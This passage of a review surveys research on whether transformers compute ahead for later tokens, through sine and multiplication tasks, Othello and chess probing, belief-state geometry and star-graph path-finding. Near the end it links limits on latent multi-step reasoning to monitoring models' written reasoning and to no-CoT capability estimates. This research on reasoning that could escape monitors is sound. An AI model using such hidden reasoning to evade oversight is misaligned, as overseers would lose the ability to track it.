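Wu and colleagues did not test whether deleting the stored sines makes the answers wrong. This omission matters less here than it would in a language model, because the ordinary model computes the sums almost exactly and has no other good way to do so. Circuit sharing cannot explain the stored sines, because sin(10xₙ) does not help predict yₙ at any position in the sequence.

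### Multiplication

Multiplication is a less artificial test, because nobody designed it to reward early computation. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 10 million products of numbers with up to eight digits, again with and without the signal from later losses. Each digit is a separate token, digits run from last to first, and zeros pad every number to a fixed length. For example, if the factors are padded to four digits, the model reads 73 as 3 7 0 0 and 45 as 5 4 0 0, and has to write their product, 3285, as 5 8 2 3 0 0 0 0.

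An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. When either number had at most three digits, both models scored at least 0.99. The table shows some of the results for longer numbers.

| Digits in first number | Digits in second number | Ordinary model | Myopic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
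| 8 | 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The myopic model does far better here than on the sines. It has twelve layers at each answer digit instead of two, and long multiplication also provides many breadcrumbs, which are computations that serve both the current digit and the next. In the example, the second column from the right adds 3 × 4, 7 × 5 and a carry of 1, which makes 48. The model needs this total both to write the 8 and to carry the 4 into the next column.

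The product 7 × 5, by contrast, does not help predict the token after the 5, because that token is another random digit. A model can compute the product as soon as the 5 arrives, but only the losses on later tokens train it to do so.

The order of the two numbers also affects accuracy, though it does not change the product. The ordinary model scores 0.99 when a four-digit number comes before an eight-digit one, but 0.51 when the order is reversed. The myopic model does better with the longer number first, scoring 0.41 against 0.26. Pre-caching could explain this. Once the first number is complete, the ordinary model can multiply it by each new digit of the second. Eight small multiplications fit a fixed amount of computation per position better than four large ones do. This explanation is a guess based only on the accuracies.

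Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models use the padding. They trained new models on numbers of up to five digits, padded to a length of either five or ten. The digits are in reverse order, so the zeros come after them. At the extra zeros after the second number, the model has seen the whole problem and only has to predict another zero or the equals sign. A model that prepares for later tokens could use these positions to work on the product.

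The ordinary model did better with the longer padding and reached 0.99 on products of two five-digit numbers. The myopic model did worse:

| Digits in each number | Myopic, padded to 5 | Myopic, padded to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

Wu and colleagues say the drop occurs because myopic training gives the model no incentive to work on the product at the zeros, and because the longer input makes it harder for attention to locate the relevant digits. That seems right, but padding is not the only factor. In the earlier experiment, a myopic model trained on a wider range of numbers multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly with a padded length of eight, so the training range evidently matters too. The ordinary model's improvement is better evidence for pre-caching than the size of the myopic model's drop.

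### When ordinary training misses the early computation

A model can fail to learn early computation even when the task rewards it. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer model with four heads per layer on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. After standard training, the model got about 81% of the individual digits right but only about 1% of the complete answers. Neither training for 60 passes through the data nor using twelve layers helped. The model learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the third-lowest, but never learned the four in between, which depend on the most products of individual digits.

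The same two-layer architecture reached 100% accuracy when trained differently. At first, the training examples included written intermediate steps between the question and the answer. Bai and colleagues then removed eight tokens of these steps after each pass through the data, until only the question and the answer were left. The model had to do the missing steps in its hidden states.

They then examined how this model multiplies. In the first layer, each attention head picks out a pair of digits, one from each number, so that the hidden state at that position can hold their product. Attention in the second layer collects the products that belong to the current answer digit. The third-lowest answer digit, for example, depends on three products from its own column and a carry. The model stores two of these products at the third digit of the second number, well before it writes any of the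 answer, so it is using the pre-caching algorithm again, this time for products instead of sines.

A second remedy raised accuracy to 99% without written steps. Bai and colleagues added a loss that trains two attention heads in the second layer to represent the running total of each column, such as the 48 in the example above. The loss applies at the answer digits, but its gradient flows back through attention to earlier positions, where it can train the model to store the products.

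Bai and colleagues' conclusion that gradient descent on next-token prediction does not encourage transformers to learn such long-range dependencies is too general, because the ordinary model of Wu and colleagues had the same objective and multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly. That model was larger, but the data are a more likely reason for the difference, since the twelve-layer model of Bai and colleagues also failed. Wu and colleagues used more than 120 times as many examples, and many of them contained shorter numbers, from which a model could learn the steps gradually. The failure does show that training on a given dataset may not teach a model a useful early computation. Early computation may therefore still help with a task even if a model shows no sign of it.

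### Majority and Conditioned Majority

The sine task separates pre-caching from breadcrumbs, but circuit sharing plays no part in it. Rofin and colleagues built two tasks in which they could remove pre-caching and circuit sharing independently. Both use a vocabulary of three tokens. A sequence starts with ten random tokens, and ten more tokens follow according to a rule. Suppose the random part is

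A B C C A B C A C C

In Majority, the rest of the sequence consists of the most frequent token in the random part, here C. In Conditioned Majority, it consists of the token that most often came directly after A, here B. If several tokens tie for first, the sequence continues with random choices among them.

Rofin and colleagues tracked the most frequent token so far in Majority and, in Conditioned Majority, whether the preceding token is A. Neither feature helps predict the next token during the random part, where every token is equally likely whatever came before. They asked whether the model represents these features there anyway and, if so, why.

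They trained two-layer models in four ways, with ten random starting points each. Myopic training removes pre-caching. Untied training, which here switches weights at the end of the random part, removes circuit sharing. The table shows the average accuracy on the first token after the random part.

| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Untied | 1.00 | 1.00 |
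| Myopic | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic and untied | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The Majority task does not need early computation. At the end of the random part, a single attention head that weights all tokens equally can find the most frequent one, so even the models without either source of early features nearly always succeed. Probes on the ordinary model can still read the running majority throughout the random part. Most of the training signal behind the feature there came from circuit sharing. The pattern changed at the tenth token, where the count first helps predict the next token. The model learns to count where the count is useful, and because it uses the same weights at every position, it also counts everywhere else. Someone who probed only the trained model might mistake this for preparation for later tokens.

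Conditioned Majority, the task mentioned earlier, needs a circuit with two attention layers. The first marks each position where the preceding token was A, so that the second can find the marked tokens and compare how often they occur. Even an accuracy of 0.76 overstates how well the myopic models do this task. Ties are common with so few tokens, and if any of the tied tokens counts as correct, as the nearly perfect scores of the other models suggest, a random guess would be right about half the time. A model can easily improve on guessing by choosing the most frequent token overall, since it is often also the most frequent one after A.

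In both tasks, probes on the random part did worst when Rofin and colleagues removed both sources, and restoring either source improved the probes' performance. For the myopic models on Conditioned Majority, however, shared weights made the feature easier to read without raising the average accuracy. This may be partly because Rofin and colleagues cut the gradient after the keys and values, which can leave a feature present without giving the model a good way to learn to use it.

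Oddly, the untied models did slightly better than the ordinary ones on Conditioned Majority. In the untied models, pre-caching clearly produced the feature during the random part. In the ordinary models, the influences showed no clear pattern, and Rofin and colleagues suspect that shared gradients from the second half of the sequence led these models to a less robust shortcut. This is plausible because the preceding token in the second half is itself a correct answer, so copying it is useful. Circuit sharing can thus supply a feature early, but it may also lead the model away from the mechanism the task was meant to require.

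### How much the construction decides

In the sine task, a model that computes sin(10xₙ) at position n must be pre-caching. The feature never helps the current prediction at any position, so the shared weights could not have learned to compute it for that purpose. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce pre-caching, even when the stored result usually goes unused.

The size of the gap, however, depends largely on choices that Wu and colleagues made so that only pre-caching would work well. If they had set the multiplier to 0.1, sin(0.1x) would be almost exactly 0.1x. A head could then average the raw numbers and get almost the right answer with no preparation, and the gap would nearly disappear. More layers could also shrink the gap by letting the model do the work at the step that uses the result, as the myopic model's perfect scores on short multiplications suggest.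 The 300-fold difference in loss is specific to one function and one small network, and it does not indicate how large the gap is for other data.

The task also never requires a trade-off between predicting the current output and preparing for a later one. At an unmarked position the model only has to copy a number, so nearly the whole network is free to compute the sine. In a language model, predicting the next word can take all the available capacity, and preparing for a later word may then make the current prediction worse. How a model trained on text handles this trade-off depends on how often early computation helps with later words and how much of that computation the next word requires anyway.

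## Board games and hidden-state processes

In a board game, a piece may have no effect on the next move but decide the game ten moves later. Nobody chose the rules to reward early computation, but they determine which facts matter now and which matter only later. Hidden Markov processes, in which an unobserved state produces the tokens, have a similar structure. Researchers can calculate what information perfect prediction requires at each point and check whether a trained model's hidden states contain more than that.

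### Squares that do not affect the next move in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a GPT-style model on lists of moves, without ever showing it the board. A non-linear probe could still recover the board from the model's hidden states with high accuracy, and editing those states to change the recovered board could change the model's moves. Linear probes did poorly, but *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that they succeed, even in a single-layer model, if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty".

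Tests of the model's behavior were less favorable. Two openings that lead to the same board should produce the same predicted moves, but Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found that a model trained on real games failed this test for most pairs. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained Othello models further on a few labeled games. A model that relied on the board would label new games by the board they reach, but these models' labels depended more on the set of legal next moves, even where the boards differed. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report more favorable evidence that their models placed the squares in the right layout with up to 99% accuracy, though a model can represent this layout without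 representing who owns each disc.

Rofin and colleagues traced the board representation to the training signal. They trained a six-layer model on about five million random games and classed a square as useful for the next prediction if flipping the color of its disc changes the set of legal moves, and as useless otherwise. Linear probes decoded the useful squares better, and the gap grew with depth, but they still decoded the useless squares better than chance. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each gradient component over the whole training run, where positive values mean that the component helped to form the feature.

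| Component | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct interval includes zero, as expected if these squares do not help the next prediction. The other two intervals are positive, with midpoints of 6.4 for circuit sharing and 1.8 for pre-caching. So circuit sharing and pre-caching both contribute to the model's representation of these squares, but breadcrumbs do not explain it.

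The relative size of the two contributions is less certain than it appears from these numbers, because the shared component also includes pre-caching at other positions. Suppose the chosen hidden state is at move 12. A loss at move 40 that trains the computation at move 28 counts as shared, since that signal does not pass through move 12. This may be why the myopic model never matched the ordinary model's accuracy and why probes could read much less of the board from it.

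The intervals also come from one training run and only the 16 central squares, so they do not cover variation between runs. The definition of "useless" is slightly too broad. When a move traps discs along two lines, flipping a disc in one of them leaves the legal moves unchanged, so that disc counts as useless even though a model that checks every line would use it.

Still, these results explain much of the dispute over whether the board representation is sound or fragile. Probes can find the whole board because circuit sharing and pre-caching supply some training signal even for useless squares. Further training on a few labels probably relies on whatever the model represents most strongly, and the direct signal strengthens the distinctions that change the legal moves. If two boards allow the same moves, only circuit sharing and pre-caching train the model to tell them apart. This account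 fits the 2025 result better than the 2024 one. Two openings that reach the same board always have the same legal moves, so a model that predicts different moves for them is wrong about the next token, and weak representation of useless squares does not by itself explain that error.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a search through possible moves with a neural network that suggests and evaluates them. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. Unlike a language model, it has one position for each of the board's 64 squares, and any square can attend to any other. Instead of predicting the next token of a text, it learned to match how often a search had visited each move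 from a given board, and to predict the result of the game.

The experiments used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not. Each has a single winning line of at least three moves, including the opponent's replies. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network works out the rook move before it chooses the knight move, its hidden state at h4 may contain information about the rook move.

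To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each board that strongly affected the network's choice but not the weaker network's. They then patched in hidden states from the changed board, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the destination of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any of the other 61 squares, which exclude the changed square and the first move's destination, averaged only 0.55.

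One attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting this attention weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads follow the legal moves of knights, bishops or rooks, and the network seems to use them to compute what a piece could do after it has moved. In puzzles with longer winning lines, Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the piece that makes the third move from passing on information from its destination. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

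Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found similar effects for the fifth move and weaker ones for the seventh, although the size of the effects depended heavily on the type of puzzle. When a puzzle had two good lines, disrupting the squares of one often made the network choose the other.

This is good evidence of look-ahead, but the look-ahead isn't pre-caching. After the opponent replies, the network starts from the new board with no access to its earlier hidden states, so nothing it computed about the third move can help it later. It represents the third move because doing so helps it choose the first. Such a feature is closest to a breadcrumb, so breadcrumbs can come from real look-ahead, as they do with "accountant" and "an".

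Chess training also rewards look-ahead more directly than most training does, because the targets come from a search that has already examined later moves. Training on ordinary text rewards look-ahead only to the extent that the writer's next word depends on what comes afterwards.

Even in chess, the network does not always play the move that its look-ahead supports. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the network's first choice at some middle layer but not in the final output. Patching and attention experiments gave much the same results as on solved puzzles, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy. The late layers, however, shifted towards safer moves, and steering against this shift recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. A search on these boards placed 93.1% of its visits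 on the correct move, so the training objective does not explain the failures. These results show that a representation of a future move can have a causal effect on the output and still be overridden by other influences.

### Belief states in hidden Markov processes

A hidden Markov process moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and produces a token at each step. An observer who knows the process but sees only the tokens can track a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

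*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeats three steps: 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who doesn't know the current step gives each a probability of 1/3. If the first token is 1, it cannot have come from the "0" step, and the "1" step is twice as likely as the random step to have produced it. The next step is therefore the random one with probability 2/3 and the "0" step with probability 1/3. If the next token is 0, those two steps are equally likely to have produced it, so the step after that is "0" or "1" with equal probability. In general, if η is the belief written as a row of probabilities and T(x) is the matrix of probabilities of producing token x while moving from one state to another, the new belief is ηT(x) divided by the sum of its entries.

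| Tokens so far | Probability that the next step is "0", "1" or random | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 50% | 25% |

The next-token prediction is the same in all three rows, but the predictions for the token after that are very different. A model that computed only what it needed to predict the next token could treat the three cases alike.

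Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two other processes and fitted a linear map from the models' hidden states to the correct beliefs. For the first process, called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal within a triangle, and the same fractal appeared in the model's 64-number hidden state. This is only weak evidence of look-ahead, because in Mess3 the belief is a linear function of the next-token probabilities.

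The second process, which is more informative, produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Once an observer knows where a group of three begins, the first bit does not help predict the second but is necessary for predicting the third. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between the model's representations of different beliefs closely matched the distances between the true beliefs, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95. For the distances between next-token predictions, the R² was only 0.31. The model therefore retains distinctions that do not affect the next token, although the researchers could see them only by combining the hidden states of all layers.

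The proposed reason is that a distinction that doesn't affect the prediction of the next token may affect the prediction of a later one, so a model that discards it will eventually do worse. For a recurrent network this follows from a theorem, because the network has to carry all its information about the past in its current state. A transformer can attend to the original bits, and Shai and colleagues offer the claim for transformers only as a hypothesis.

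The extra information could come from pre-caching. It could also come from circuit sharing, because the layers that combine recent bits to predict the third bit run at every position. Some of it may be present even without training, because the hidden state starts with an encoding of the current token. These experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, but myopic and untied training on the same process could.

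In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how a transformer computes beliefs about Mess3. Attention adds up contributions from past tokens, with smaller weights for more distant ones. The resulting fractal differs from the correct belief geometry, which appears only in the final output. So the model seems to build each belief from the past tokens instead of updating a finished belief stored at the preceding position. If so, the geometry in Mess3 gives no particular support to pre-caching.

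### The search for belief states in language models

Belief states are hard to find in models of ordinary text because nobody can list the hidden states behind it. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once. He found 13 groups of features whose combined activity resembled a triangle or tetrahedron, the shape of beliefs over three or four states. In five groups, position within the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than any single feature did, at least in part of the shape. None of three random groups passed this test. One of the five, apparently related to grammatical person, also had the highest steering score, 0.42, but a random group reached 0.36. Levinson rightly calls the evidence preliminary. The main test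 also concerns only the next token, so it cannot show whether the model computes anything for later tokens.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known hidden state to text to avoid the problem of unknown states. Gemma-2-2B generated 400,000 short documents while being steered along one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the active direction had a 5% chance of changing to one of its two neighbors. A small transformer trained on these documents learned to track the direction. A probe identified it at 58% of tokens, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how Gemma generated the text. Probe accuracy was 52% for a model trained on text in which the direction could change to any of the other seven. The two models did equally well before the first change in a document, so the first model's advantage probably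 came from having learned which directions were likely to follow.

Breadcrumbs, meaning features that help predict the next token and also happen to help with later ones, are enough to explain this result. A direction lasts about 20 tokens on average, so knowing it helps with many predictions in a row, much as knowing that a sentence is in French does. Knowing the neighbors also helps predict the first word after the direction changes.

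In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six ordinary language models long sequences of letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, without training the models on any of these processes. Linear probes recovered beliefs about the processes' hidden states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Some of that accuracy reflects simpler patterns, since probes also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before. But for two of the four families of processes, the models' activations contained more information about the beliefs than the next-token probabilities could explain.

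When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief at the last ten positions with a different one, the model's prediction moved towards what the new belief implied. But a belief also determines the next-token probabilities, and that part alone could have changed the output, so this result does not show that the model uses the information beyond those probabilities. They therefore also steered the belief in directions that leave the probabilities unchanged. Probes could detect the change in later layers, but it is unresolved whether the change affects predictions at later positions, as it would have to if the model had pre-cached the information. Even if it does, that would not show how the ability arose, because the models learned it from text and the processes appeared only in the prompt.

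## Path-finding tasks and the limits of learned look-ahead

Training may fail to produce look-ahead even when a task requires it, as happened with the multiplication models of Bai and colleagues. Path-finding puzzles are well suited to studying such failures because researchers can set exactly how many steps ahead a model must look before it writes its first token.

### Why only the first step is hard

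A star graph has a start node in the center and several branches of equal length. This one has two branches:

7 → 3 → 12 → 5

7 → 9 → 1 → 8

The prompt lists the edges in random order, then gives the start and a goal at the end of one of the branches:

12→5, 7→9, 3→12, 1→8, 7→3, 9→1; start 7, goal 5

The model has to write the path 7, 3, 12, 5. Only the 3 is hard to predict, because 7 has edges to both 3 and 9, and neither edge is enough to determine which branch leads to 5. The model can find the right branch by working backwards from the goal, from 5 to 12 to 3, which comes directly after the start. The remaining tokens are easy because only one edge leaves 3 and only one leaves 12. The node numbers are random in every example, so the model has to learn a general method.

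The nodes further along the branch determine the next token, as "accountant" determines "an". The loss on the 3 therefore trains the search directly, and most of the search need not be pre-caching. Some of the groundwork is pre-caching, because recording at 12 that 3 came before it does not help predict the next random node in the list. Training fails because this direct signal is very hard to learn from.

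### The teacher-forcing shortcut

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba (which has a different architecture) to write the whole path. Each training set had 200,000 examples, all with the same number and length of branches. On new graphs of the same shape, the models' accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of branches, because they had learned to pick a branch at random and follow it.

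The explanation starts with teacher forcing, which puts the correct 3 in the model's input when it is learning to predict 12. The model only has to find the edge that starts with 3 and copy the other end. It learns this shortcut quickly, and the losses on 12 and 5 then fall almost to zero. Without the shortcut, those losses could have trained the model to reconstruct the path from the prompt, including the first step. Instead they supply almost no gradient, which leaves only the loss on the 3.

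That one loss is a poor guide because the search is a chain of lookups and the loss depends only on the final result. If any lookup is wrong, the answer is no better than a guess, even if all the others are right. With four lookups and ten candidate operations for each, only one of the 10,000 combinations lowers the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that the time needed to learn such a task grows exponentially with the number of steps. However, gradient descent does not try combinations one by one, so the proof is better evidence that the task is hard to learn than of how long a real network would take.

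Their experiments support the explanation. When they gave a trained model a random neighbor of the start as the first step, it followed that branch to the end nearly 100% of the time, whether or not the branch led to the goal. When they had models write the path backwards from the goal, so that every token needed just one lookup, even models trained from scratch learned the task. Hiding the correct path during training, which forces a model to predict several tokens ahead, also worked on some of the easier graphs.

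On star graphs, the model makes its mistake at the first token because it never learned how to choose that token. This is a different problem from the accumulation of small errors, which is the more familiar objection to next-token prediction. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token answer contains a mistake 87% of the time. But a model that makes such errors might still have learned a good plan, and checking and backtracking could then correct them.

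Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found that the shortcut is only part of the cause. He first confirmed the failure with an unlimited supply of new graphs, even when each had only nine nodes. He then made the task learnable, still with next-token prediction, through small changes to the training data, such as mixing branches of different lengths or placing the goal anywhere along a branch instead of always at its end. Both changes leave the shortcut available but add easier versions of the same search. If the goal is two steps from the start, a single lookup finds the answer, and a model that has learned one lookup can build on it.

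He also had models write out the first and last node of every branch before the path. Listing these nodes requires no choice between branches, because the model only has to get from one end of each branch to the other. Only 4 of 80 training runs succeeded, so the difficulty seems to come mostly from chaining the lookups rather than from choosing a branch.

The models succeeded on small graphs, and did so less often as the graphs grew. Success also depended on fresh data. Under the original conditions, which included a fixed set of 200,000 examples, moving the goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) likewise attributes some of the disagreement between studies to whether the models saw new graphs in every batch.

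### Learning from easy and hard cases together

A very small transformer can learn to search much further if it is trained on a suitable mix of examples. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) used more general graphs, whose branches can split and rejoin, and asked the model only for the next node on a path to the goal. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a model trained on them did badly on longer searches. They therefore built training data in which every search length up to 20 was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. A model with six layers and hidden states of only 16 numbers, trained on 883 million such examples, was almost perfect at every length. A model trained on lengths up to 12 also succeeded at lengths 13 and 14, but not at longer ones.

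To find out how the model did this, the researchers identified which attention weights affected the answer and what information each one depended on. Each node's position stores the set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer merges these sets. In the star graph above, one layer could record that 3 leads to 12 and 12 leads to 5, and the next could combine these to record that 3 leads to 5. The joined paths can double in length at every layer, so six layers are enough for 20 steps.

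This success has two limits. First, the model had no causal mask, so every position could read the whole graph and the goal, which is impossible in an ordinary language model. Second, with the number of layers fixed at eight, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero as the graphs grew, and larger models did not reliably help. Results were similar for models with a causal mask.

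Training on a mix of easy and hard cases does not always work either. *SanSi* (2026) describes a puzzle in which each person says that another is lying or telling the truth, and the model has to decide whether the last one is truthful. Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, was trained on chains of one to eight statements, but its accuracy stayed above 75% only on chains of up to three. A model that runs its layers repeatedly before answering reached 11 statements after four rounds. Training lasted only 2,000 steps, but even with four times as many, Qwen3.5-4B remained at chance on chains longer than eight.

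### How deep a search models discover by themselves

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how far models get without any easier cases to build on in *The Depth Ceiling*. They returned to star graphs but trained models to output only the first node after the start. This removes the teacher-forcing shortcut, because the model is never given part of the answer as input, but it also removes any help from the later nodes. In each training run, all graphs had the same number of branches, k, and the same depth, m, which is the number of nodes on a branch after the start.

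The example above has a depth of 3. Working back from node 5 to node 3 takes two lookups, and Xu and colleagues count the final link to the start as a third step. They excluded depth 2, where the answer is the node next to the goal.

Because guessing is right more often when there are fewer branches, they converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A skill score of 0 means chance performance and 1 means perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. Under the study's definition, a model has latent planning capacity at a given depth if its skill is significantly above zero for at least one of five branch numbers (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10). The significance level is strict, at 0.00001, but a low score can still qualify. With ten branches and 100 test graphs, an accuracy of 26% is enough. This mattered little for the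 trained models, because nearly all their scores were close to 0 or 1.

Xu and colleagues trained a fresh copy of each model at each depth, starting at 3 and increasing the depth until the model failed with every number of branches. The table shows the greatest depth each model learned. Qwen is a family of open models from Alibaba, and the number after the hyphen is the number of weights in billions.

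| Model | Training graphs per run | Greatest depth learned | Branch numbers learned at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million weights | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | All five |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | All five |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

Xu and colleagues trained the small transformer from scratch and fine-tuned the other models, which were pretrained language models. Even GPT-4o got only two steps deeper than the small transformer. Adding layers (up to 32), adding attention heads or using larger hidden states did not get the small transformer past depth 3.

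A model first learned to name any one of the start's k neighbors, which gives an accuracy of 1/k. Then its accuracy either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed at chance while the model memorized its training graphs. One would expect this if the loss rewards only a complete chain of lookups.

The result at depth 3 is compatible with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, although Xu and colleagues present it as a contradiction. Bachmann and Nagarajan's graphs with a path length of 5, counting the start, have a depth of 4 by Xu and colleagues' count, and the small transformer also fails at that depth.

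The comparison between small and large models is less reliable. GPT-4o trained on just 100 graphs per run, a thousandth as many as the small transformer, so its limit might reflect a lack of data. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might help, though they consider it unlikely because the failures are so abrupt. The last column of the table also shows that GPT-4o learned depth-5 graphs with three, five and ten branches but not with four. Since the depth was the same in each case, this gap is probably due to chance differences between training runs. A ceiling of five is therefore a rough estimate of where training usually fails under these conditions, and repeated runs could change it.

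Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they tested the model by prompting, with its written reasoning switched off. It reached depth 5 without examples and depth 7 with three solved examples, but failed at depth 8. They treat 7 as a lower bound on the depth it could learn through fine-tuning, because no other model did better with prompting than with fine-tuning. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-5.4 was trained on. It may have seen many search problems of different lengths, in which case its depth of 7 is not comparable with the depths of 3 to 5 in the table.

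### Backtracking in the attention pattern

To see how the small transformer solves depth 3, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the final position's attention to edges goes to the correct branch. With k branches, this share would be 1/k if the model attended to all edges equally. In the failed models at depth 4, it was almost exactly 1/k (0.34 for three branches and 0.10 for ten). In successful models with at least three branches, it was well above 1/k. With four or five branches, the early layers attended to the goal and later layers to edges progressively closer to the start, as they would if the model were tracing the path backwards.

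With two branches, even the successful model divided its attention about equally. Xu and colleagues suggest that it follows one branch and picks the other if the first does not reach the goal.

These patterns show where the model reads, but Xu and colleagues did not patch or delete anything to confirm that the answer depends on what it reads there. They also looked only at the final position, so they could have missed computation at earlier ones, including any pre-caching. Tracing the path back from the goal is not pre-caching, because it can begin only when the goal appears at the end of the prompt, and it serves the very next token. Joining edges while reading the list would be pre-caching, as in the sine task, because the connections needed depend on a goal that has not yet appeared.

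### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

A model may fail at depth 6 because the network cannot perform six steps in one pass or because training did not find weights that do so. Xu and colleagues call the second problem a failure of discovery and distinguish it from the ability to execute a strategy once the model has learned it.

The paper's best evidence comes from testing models at depths they had not trained on. Every model trained directly on depth 6 performed at chance. Yet models trained only on depth 5 did better than chance on deeper graphs, up to depth 8. These models could therefore carry out at least part of a depth-6 search, which training directly at that depth did not teach.

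Execution also has limits, because performance declined as the graphs got deeper. Many wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch but too far along it, which in the example would mean answering 12 instead of 3. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. The model had apparently worked backward from the goal and stopped too soon.

When Xu and colleagues trained the language models to write the nodes from the goal back to the start, the models needed only about 20 training updates. Their skill was 0.99 or higher even at depth 20, the deepest tested. The models can therefore read the graph and follow an edge. This result does not show that they could perform 20 steps in a single pass, because each written node needs only one new lookup.

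A more direct test removes the written steps gradually, as Bai and colleagues did for multiplication. With this training, the small transformer reached depth 6 instead of 3 on the simplest graphs, which have two branches, but still got no further than depth 3 on graphs with three or more branches. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) changed the training for the same task in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* and reached at least five times as many steps as with training on the answer alone, which stopped at two or three. Xu and colleagues credit Saparov and colleagues' mixed training with at least 15 steps.

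*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on what a transformer can do without writing out steps. No training method can remove these limits, even if the model first learns with written steps. They apply to tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Path-finding is less restricted because a transformer can join several parts of a path at once, so on star graphs the look-ahead depth that models discover when trained only on answers is well below what their layers allow. Xu and colleagues also use the difficulty of discovering look-ahead to argue for monitoring models' written reasoning.

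Trained models show similar abilities on other tasks when they answer without written reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tables in which each answer is the key to the next lookup. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model chained two or three lookups perfectly and four with more than 75% accuracy. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeds without written reasoning on about half of the tasks that take a person three minutes. The task length at which frontier models succeed half the time has doubled roughly every year, with a wide 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. GPT-5.4's limit of seven steps is therefore unlikely to last. None of these results covers GPT-6 Astra, which chains facts without written reasoning much better than its predecessor.

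### Graphs stored in the weights

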